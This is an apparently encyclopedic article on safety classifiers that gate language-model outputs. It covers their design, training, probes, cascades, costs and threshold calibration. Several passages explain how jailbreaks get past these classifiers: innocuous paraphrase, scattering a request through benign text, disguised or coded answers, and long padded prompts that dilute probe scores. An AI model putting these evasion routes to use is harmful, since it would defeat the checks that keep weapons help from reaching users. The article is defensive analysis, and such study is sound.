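# Learned safety classifiers as the sole gatekeepers of AI model outputs

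## What it means for a classifier alone to decide what a model may say

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text for harm, and its score determines whether a user receives the text. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, run classifiers alongside the main model, chiefly to keep it from helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around that training with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. If jailbreaks did not work, there would be much less need for classifiers.

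In some cases the classifier is the sole gatekeeper, meaning that no other safeguard would stop an output it allows. Most of the public evidence about such cases comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which has described its classifiers in more detail than its competitors have. The best-documented systems are therefore Anthropic's, and Anthropic also did much of the testing.

### The path of a request

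When a user sends a question, the protected model (the one the classifier guards) starts to write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The classifier takes in the text and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. An ordinary program blocks the exchange if the score is above a set threshold and otherwise lets the text reach the user.

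Designs differ in what the classifier reads and in what happens when it flags something. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, in which one classifier scores the question before the model answers and another scores the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through, though the user may already have read the beginning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single exchange classifier that replaced the pair. It reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

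A classifier's score doesn't block text by itself; other software has to act on it. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their system, the classifier flagged harmful text in one participant's attack, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. This made it look as though the participant had beaten the system completely.

The classifier itself can err by blocking harmless content (a false positive) or letting harmful content through (a false negative). Lowering the score at which content is blocked reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no threshold eliminates both if some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones. False positives can also be deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company intentionally blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign so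 that fewer dangerous ones get through.

### A written rule and a learned score

The alternative to a learned score is an explicit rule, which is a written condition that a program or person can apply and check without a trained model. One example is a blocklist, where the program blocks any text that contains a listed term. Another is a permission table, which sets out which accounts may use which functions.

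Two requests illustrate how each works. The first, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses as an example, asks for the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent. The formula is in encyclopedias, and knowing it gets nobody much closer to making the substance. The second asks for real help with purifying a restricted chemical, in innocent wording that contains no term on the list.

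A blocklist that includes "sarin" wrongly blocks the first request and wrongly lets the second through. A permission table does not check content. If it gives only vetted laboratories access to the model, they get both answers and the public gets neither. A finer table could bar unvetted accounts from asking about chemical weapons, but then something, usually a classifier, has to recognise those questions.

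A learned classifier should do better on both requests, because its score can depend on a text's meaning as well as its words. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on paraphrased and translated versions of harmful material for this reason. But classifiers still make mistakes in both cases. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 protections, which centered on classifiers, often blocked the sarin question even though they were not intended to. Harmless-sounding paraphrase was one of the two main strategies in the most successful attacks that Sharma and colleagues received. They doubt that these attacks defeated the classifier, and think the attackers mostly exploited a grading scheme that gave points for technical detail even when it would not help someone with bad intentions. That is plausible, since watering down a question tends to water down the answer. But the grading did find some of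 the harmful information in answers that the classifier had let through.

A blocklist is easier for an outsider to check than a learned classifier, though that doesn't make it the better filter. Anyone who has the list can work out the decision on any text without running the system, name the term responsible, and propose deleting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, similarly writes in its survey of safeguards that pattern-matching tools give consistent, deterministic results for specific checks but miss anything that depends on nuance or context.

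A learned score may also be based on a written document. Anthropic generates its classifier's training data from what it calls a constitution, a natural-language list of allowed and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues consider it an advantage of the method that a reader can learn the classifier's intended behaviour from this list. But a change to the constitution, unlike an edit to a blocklist, takes effect only through retraining, and the retrained classifier may not behave as intended. When Anthropic decided in the summer of 2026 that Fable 5 should answer more biology questions, it rewrote the constitution, generated new training data from it, retrained the classifier, and then had to test whether the new version still caught harmful requests.

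Outsiders are in a weaker position than the company, since they can usually only send questions and watch what happens. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The list helps, but it describes current intentions and warns that the classifiers may change. Users normally get no reason for an individual block. In a 2025 comment on an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets and seeing the reply stop mid-sentence. That sentence had mentioned "biological monitoring" and the word "enhanced", so Sotala guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered a bioengineering filter. The guess may well be right, but a user has no way to confirm it.

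### From keyword lists to weapons classifiers

Online services first moderated text with keyword lists. The best-known failure of these lists was in 1996, when AOL's profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts. Trained classifiers came next. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released one in 2017 that scored online comments for toxicity, and OpenAI offered developers another in 2022 that covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a language model trained to label both users' questions to a chatbot and its answers. Anyone could download it and adapt its list of categories. The Frontier Model Forum's survey describes more recent open models of this kind, including Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion.

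The early systems dealt mostly with offensive or illegal content, where one miss among thousands does limited damage. Classifiers for weapons-related content have a harder job, because even a few misses could help someone do great harm. Sharma and colleagues published their design in January 2025, and in May Anthropic put classifiers of this type in front of Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to argue that their best models were safe because they lacked dangerous biological abilities, but by August 2025 all four said that the models might have these abilities and that safeguards, mainly classifiers, would prevent misuse. Stein-Perlman found the evidence reasonable though incomplete at Anthropic and OpenAI, almost absent at Google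 DeepMind, and dubious at xAI, which mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. In 2026 Anthropic widened its own classifiers to cover offensive cybersecurity and, for a time, most of biology and chemistry.

### When the classifier is the sole gatekeeper

Companies rarely describe a classifier as their only safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically combine several safeguards, and Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. But the classifier alone can still decide a particular case when the model's own refusals have been defeated, no explicit rule covers the request, and the model has the dangerous capability.

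Jailbreaks commonly defeat models' refusals. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when the company adopted its standard for protecting dangerous models. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, and Sharma and colleagues add that the answers must be detailed and specific.

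Universality matters because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this independence, since whatever worked on the first question will probably work on the tenth. The argument is weaker for harms that need only one or two good answers, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower there.

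In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers blocked far more attacks than refusal training did. One test used a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which people were paid to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Training the model to refuse reduced this to about 14%, adding a classifier on the input reduced it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the output reduced it to 0.5%. In a separate test, which used machine-assembled jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against a model relying on its refusals and under 5% succeeded against the same model with classifiers.

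Cunningham and colleagues argue in a footnote that a classifier's robustness is the main determinant of the whole system's robustness. They wanted to compare two classifier systems that guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and they argue that the mismatch hardly matters for this reason. They cite the earlier Anthropic paper, which is decent evidence with some limits. Both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and later models may refuse more reliably. The first sample also consists of prompts that people wrote to get past classifiers, often by making a question sound harmless, and such prompts would tend to get past a model's refusals too. Refusal training presumably does much more against crude requests, but nobody needs a sole gatekeeper for those, so the sample seems about right for this question.

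The condition about rules is easy to meet, as the paraphrased chemistry request showed. A list of layers can mislead here, because several of the safeguards that companies name cannot stop an individual answer. Offline monitoring finds jailbreaks in stored traffic, often more accurately than a live classifier can, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not allow immediate intervention. Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting jailbreaks, improve the next version of the classifier. Access controls do act before delivery, but in Anthropic's 2025 system they exempted vetted customers from the classifier, which does not stop a member of the public whom the classifier has missed.

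A request that the classifier misses does little harm if the model isn't capable of giving a dangerous answer. The jailbreak can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This gives defenders some reassurance, but not much, because the two results are so far apart. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that attackers could find methods that degrade the model's answers less.

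Claude Fable 5 is the clearest public example of a model whose general release depends on its safeguards. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the more than 95% of sessions in which no classifier fired, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the independent newsletter Understanding AI, said the filters were so strict because Fable would have Mythos's hacking abilities without them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, again describes one model under two names and credits the safeguards with making general release possible.

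On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The administration said it feared that hostile actors would bypass the models' guardrails with jailbreaks, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

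Fable also has safety training, so its classifier is not the sole gatekeeper for every request. The model itself may well refuse a user who asks outright for ransomware. The classifier is the only safeguard when a user with an ordinary account has found a way past that training and makes a request that matches no written rule. If the classifier misses the exchange, that user gets an answer from a Mythos-class model. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days and may find the jailbreak in its records, but only after the user has received the answer.

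## Building the classifier: from written policy to live scoring

Sharma and colleagues build a classifier in five steps. They write a constitution, have a language model generate examples of what the constitution allows and restricts, reword and translate those examples to make more, and add harmless text from other sources. Finally, they fine-tune an existing language model on the whole collection, which means they continue its training on this one task. The finished classifier scores text using the boundary it learned from the examples, without referring to the constitution. Each of the five steps can move that boundary away from the written one.

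### Writing the constitution

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published concerns chemical weapons. Its restricted part covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled class. It also covers ways around export controls and supplier checks. The permitted part is much longer and includes everyday and school chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and fireworks, as well as ordinary requests unrelated to chemistry, such as workout plans. It also includes a long list of crimes that do not involve chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, writing ransomware and making a bomb.

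"Harmless" therefore means only that the content is outside this classifier's scope. A classifier trained on this document should let a ransomware request through, so anyone who relies on it alone needs to know what it doesn't cover.

Some of the permitted entries look odd on their own, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. Purification, scaling up and release systems also appear in the restricted part, so these entries are presumably there to keep the classifier from flagging text for these terms alone.

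The document is also vague in places. It permits "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons without defining where basic information ends. In such places, the document sets no exact boundary from which the classifier could deviate, and the training examples end up determining one.

### From categories to examples

Sharma and colleagues turn the categories into text by prompting a "helpful-only" model, which answers dangerous questions because it was never trained to refuse them. The model writes questions across all the categories, with both harmful and harmless answers to each. The classifier therefore learns the generating model's interpretation of each category. If that model writes only textbook-style questions about purification, the training data will contain few questions phrased the way a real buyer of chemicals might ask them.

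The training data can also contain more mundane errors. Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses or goes off topic, and a refusal filed among the harmful answers gives the classifier a wrong label to learn from. Sharma's team filters out such responses with another prompted model, and lists this step among the details that builders tend to miss.

The team next varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), wrapping them in known jailbreak formats, and combining these changes. Each variant keeps the label of the original example, which is correct only if the meaning hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues checked this for their test prompts by comparing the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original and discarding prompts whose answers overlapped too little. A builder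 would want a similar check on the training data. Still, classifiers trained with more kinds of variation were generally more robust, so the variety seems to be worth some wrong labels.

The clearest case of drift in the paper came from automated red-teaming, in which a model writes new attacks to serve as training data. This data improved the classifiers in the team's first system, but the team left it out when building the chemical-weapons classifiers. Preliminary experiments had shown that the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the restricted categories and made the labels noisy, a problem nobody could have found by reading the constitution.

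### Harmless data and the starting model

The harmless training text comes partly from a fixed pool, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than its users, and partly from the permitted half of the constitution. Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the text from the constitution and found that including it improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because the team sets the threshold so that the system blocks no more than a fixed share of harmless text. If the classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, the team has to raise the threshold, and more harmful text then scores below it.

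The permitted list is also the natural place to correct mistakes. In preliminary experiments the team reduced false positives by finding categories that one version blocked too often, adding them to the list and retraining. This method depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA, although the constitution does not restrict advanced chemistry as such. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry. There is some evidence for this, since larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. The permitted list may also contribute, because most of the chemistry on it is the kind found in kitchens and classrooms.

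The choice of model to fine-tune also matters. The team compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The first was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the third was the second with further training to be helpful only. The first made the best classifier, probably because a finished chatbot has already been trained partly on someone else's policy about what is harmful. For example, a model trained to treat all talk of explosives as harmful is likely to keep doing so in a task where only chemical weapons count.

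The last source of drift is the fixed set of instructions that accompanies each conversation sent to the input classifier. These instructions contain a criterion that appears in neither half of the constitution, so the constitution alone doesn't fully describe what the system blocks. The classifier must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the content, and must also flag text that is completely unintelligible. The rule would apply to someone who wants to practise an invented language with Claude. Sharma and colleagues disclose it elsewhere in their paper, and their reason for it concerns what their other classifier could read.

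### Classifiers that read the policy

A different design gives the classifier the policy itself instead of labelled examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a written policy and some content, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which never sees the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Policy-reading models need training too. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool behind the release, by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

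The main advantage is that an edit to the policy takes effect the next time the model reads it, whereas Anthropic had to generate new data and retrain when it wanted Fable 5 to answer more biology questions. OpenAI often launches a new model under a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns what the real risks are. Developers can also write policies that no AI company would train a classifier for, such as a gaming forum's rule about posts on cheating. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for younger users, written as prompts for the same models.

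The drawbacks are lower accuracy and greater computing needs. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard and may be the better choice for complex risks. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and about 32% for the general-purpose models that OpenAI had started from. These scores are lower than they would be for any single policy, but they are still low for something that might be the only safeguard.

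One outside comparison is more favourable. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave the smaller model the 14 hazard categories of Meta's Llama Guard as its policy. The smaller model did better against jailbreaks than Llama Guard, but worse than the paper's own model, which is trained to draft an answer and check it before replying. The paper also used Llama Guard to grade the results, so this is weak evidence either way.

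Reasoning about a policy takes much more computing than producing a score. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. The larger open model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI limits the computation by sending only some content to the reasoning model. It also sometimes runs the check asynchronously, so that the user does not have to wait for the verdict. This is a reasonable compromise when other safeguards exist, but a sole gatekeeper that gives its verdict after delivery cannot stop a harmful output from reaching the user. *RealGuard* (2026) describes one attempt to reduce the computation such reasoning needs. The model reasons in internal numerical states instead of written text, and a separate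 component writes a short explanation when somebody wants to audit a decision.

A model given the policy may not apply it. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can include hallucinated content, such as language that does not reflect the policy, so the reasoning helps a reviewer but does not prove why the model reached its verdict. Rewriting the instructions may also help less than expected. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested eight other prompts for a Gemini model used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and none was significantly better than the existing prompt.

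Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first had outsiders attack classifiers that worked from a prompt, then moved to fine-tuned ones because these let them fix weaknesses systematically and run smaller models. In their tests, classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku were more robust and cheaper than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a prompt, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models follow written policies better than these 2024 models, but a trained classifier still looks like the better main safeguard for weapons content, where the policy changes slowly and every exchange needs a check. A model prompted with the policy suits a new harm for which nobody has collected examples yet.

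### Question, answer or both

An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict from the question alone whether the answer will be dangerous. An output classifier evaluates the answer itself, however the user worded the question. Checking the answer was the main attraction of the pair Sharma and colleagues built, since many well-known jailbreaks disguise only the question.

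An answer's meaning can depend on the question. "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about paint or poison. An attacker can exploit this by setting up a private vocabulary in the question, so that the answer looks innocent without it. The output classifier could not decode such answers, which is why the rule against ciphers and new languages required the input classifier to block every attempt to arrange a code, including harmless ones.

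Further tests by Cunningham and colleagues showed that this arrangement was vulnerable. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer, because neither classifier had all the information it needed.

An exchange classifier first reads the question, then reads the question and answer together as the model writes, a batch of tokens at a time. Disguised answers are easier to recognise in this context, and a request split into scattered pieces often becomes visible once the model starts putting them together. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier over the whole exchange, with no special training. In red-teaming, the rate of serious failures fell by about half. The new system cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a model the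 size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now read every answer.

Even a whole conversation may provide too little context if someone spreads a project over many of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a model with very strong hacking abilities, mentions monitoring across conversations. OpenAI has expanded the context available to the monitors for accounts it considers high-risk.

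### Scoring an unfinished answer

A classifier that works while the answer streams has to judge unfinished text, but its training labels describe complete answers. To handle this, Sharma and colleagues add a component to the output classifier that produces a score after every token. Training compares each score with the label of the full answer and penalises the difference.

In use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good, so what matters is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum directly is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns. The team therefore starts with the individual scores and shifts gradually to the maximum:

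p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max[s(1), …, s(t)]

Here s(t) is the score at token t, and p(t) is the prediction that training compares with the label. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Streaming reduces accuracy. Both of the team's classifiers did better when they predicted the next word of a sentence about whether the text was harmful. The team used that method for inputs but chose a less accurate one for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

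With live scoring, a block can come too late. Sharma and colleagues ran their system on 10,000 answers from jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 96.7% of the attempts. They then cut each answer that the output classifier had stopped at the point where its score crossed the threshold, and had a model judge the part that a user would have seen. That part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, which is just over a third of the 3.3% that the system didn't block at all.

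### Two stages instead of one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a capable classifier on every exchange wastes a lot of computing. A cascade first screens each exchange with a classifier that uses less computing, then passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses some extra computing but does not by itself block a user.

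In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and roughly 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first stage uses about 0.33 units on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, which matches the figure they report, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

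In a cascade, the second classifier never checks what the first one passes, so however good it is, it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the first scored as harmless. In this system, the weaker first model alone decided about 90% of the traffic. This matters when assessing a sole gatekeeper because published results for the stronger model on its own would not reveal the exchanges the first model missed.

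### The linear probe

The cheaper first stage was a linear probe. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

In this formula, ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The sum inside the brackets is called the logit, written z(t) below. It can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half.

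The probe adds little computation because the protected model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed set of red-teaming exchanges succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

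A basic probe has two weaknesses, and the team changed the training to address each. One is that a single odd token can produce a very high score. During training they therefore average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

The average is high only when signs of harm are fairly consistent over a stretch of text. The live system instead uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running value, so that it has to store only one number. The live score therefore differs slightly from the one used in training.

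The other weakness comes from labels that cover the entire exchange. Suppose that two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the paragraph is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push its score towards one half. The paragraph is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving the tokens unequal weight in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

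loss = Σ w(t) · BCE(y, σ(z̄(t))), where w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The sums run over all scored positions in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

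If an exchange has only two positions, with averaged logits of −4 and +4, the second gets 99.97% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, but it receives nearly the full penalty for a false alarm at the second position of a harmless one. This matches live use, where one flag blocks everything that follows. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

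The probe is another step removed from the constitution because its labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which had learned from generated examples. Labels taken straight from the generated data worked about as well, so the extra step seems to have done little damage. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It also works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so each new model needs a new probe.

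When the probe's score is high enough, the production system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The final score thus depends on both stages. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores because the two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is partly because the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes less often than two ordinary classifiers do. In that experiment, they chose the weights on the same data they used to report the result, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did nearly as well.

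### What the four systems cost

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing that their four systems need, counting the older pair of classifiers as 100.

| System | What reads the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | An input classifier and a smaller output classifier | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on everything, a larger one on about 10% | 27.8 |
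| Production system | A linear probe on everything, a classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The production figures come from a month-long trial that began in December 2025. The system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of it. Almost all of the remaining computation comes from the second-stage classifier, which runs on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of 3, so the two-stage design itself contributed a factor of less than 2. Replacing the first stage with a probe cut compute by a further factor of 8.

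These percentages are relative to the older classifiers, not to the cost of serving the protected model. Sharma and colleagues found in early 2025 that a similar pair of classifiers added 23.7% to that cost. If the last-generation system in the table added about the same, the production system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough guess, since the models differ, but if the added cost is anywhere near that low, it is no longer a good reason to leave traffic unchecked.

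### How OpenAI and Google arrange the same parts

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide whether content belongs to the subject, and then has Safety Reasoner judge that content against a detailed list of categories. The first stage in Anthropic's system looks for jailbreaks and harmful content instead. Recognising a subject is easier, and outsiders can more easily check whether the filter got it right. However, nearly all of a working biologist's questions go on to Safety Reasoner, which takes more compute. A topic filter can also miss a request that disguises its subject, and then Safety Reasoner never checks it.

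When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added classifiers that read the activations of the two larger versions, Sol and Terra (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). When the activations suggest that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In Anthropic's production system, the probe's score counts towards the final decision, whereas OpenAI's activation classifier only triggers the check. The pause should reduce the number of harmful fragments that reach the user before a block, provided that the activation classifier reacts early enough.

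Google also uses probes to protect Gemini. Those Kramár and colleagues describe look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They read only the user's input, so they have the weaknesses of any input classifier. The probe passes requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always triggers the second classifier.

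Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár's team also reports a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error rate also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which is sensible for a product with very few attackers among its users. A team whose classifier is the only barrier to a weapons recipe would probably choose other weights, and might then prefer a different probe.

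The most useful finding for builders is that a probe's accuracy on long inputs depends heavily on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in prompts padded with computer code to as much as a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few harmful tokens hardly change such an average. Using the highest single score instead causes false alarms, because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár's team acknowledges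 that none of this made the probes much harder to beat for attackers who adapt.

These results leave open how well Anthropic's probe handles very long inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, so their comparison shows little about inputs fifty times as long. Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe with a similar moving average. It caught more than 98% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That probe lacked the weighted loss, which is designed to reduce such false alarms, so Anthropic's version may do much better. A builder who plans to accept very long inputs should test Anthropic's probe on them before relying on it.

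## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to blocked requests

Builders can set a classifier's threshold by deciding how much ordinary traffic they are willing to block, then finding the score cutoff that blocks that much. They can't treat the score as the probability of harm, because training data contain a far larger share of harmful text than real traffic does.

### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

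Cunningham and colleagues calibrated each of their classifiers to block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To calibrate this way, a team runs the classifier over the collection and records the highest score in each conversation, since one score above the threshold is enough for a block. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest of these scores. Nobody has to label the conversations, because almost all are harmless, so the flag rate is very close to the false-positive rate.

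Calibration also lets the team compare classifiers. One classifier might score most attacks at 0.9 and another at 0.6, even though both separate attacks from chemistry homework equally well. If the team sets each threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat, it can compare how many attacks each classifier misses.

Measuring rates this low requires large samples. If a team calibrates on 10,000 conversations, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true flag rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.18%. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions on a few hundred synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. That is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate the WildChat calibration allows, would still have about a 5% chance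 of flagging none of 300.

The sample also has to resemble the traffic the classifier will screen. Cunningham's team set the thresholds for the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic the pair flagged 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. WildChat overstated the two rates by different amounts, and it would probably understate them for a company with many biologists among its customers.

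### Flag rates in production

Sharma and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.38% on production traffic in early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% for the system they tested in December 2025. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. In Cunningham's tests, the team's own version of the older design flagged 0.073%, so the new system reduced the rate by about a third. The new system flagged slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the first cascade (0.036%), but it had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four, so the extra blocks may well be worth it.

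The December test was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic but did not block any of it. This is a good way to measure a flag rate without annoying users, but it can't show what they do after a block. Many will presumably rephrase and try again, which could add flags that a shadow deployment doesn't count.

### Why most blocks are wrong

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. For illustration, suppose that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier blocks 0.05% of all traffic and catches 95% of the harmful exchanges. That makes 5,000 blocks a day, but only ten exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches about 9.5 of them on average. The other 4,990 or so blocks are false positives. As a formula:

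share of blocks that are correct = (harmful share × detection rate) / flag rate = (0.000001 × 0.95) / 0.0005 = 0.19%

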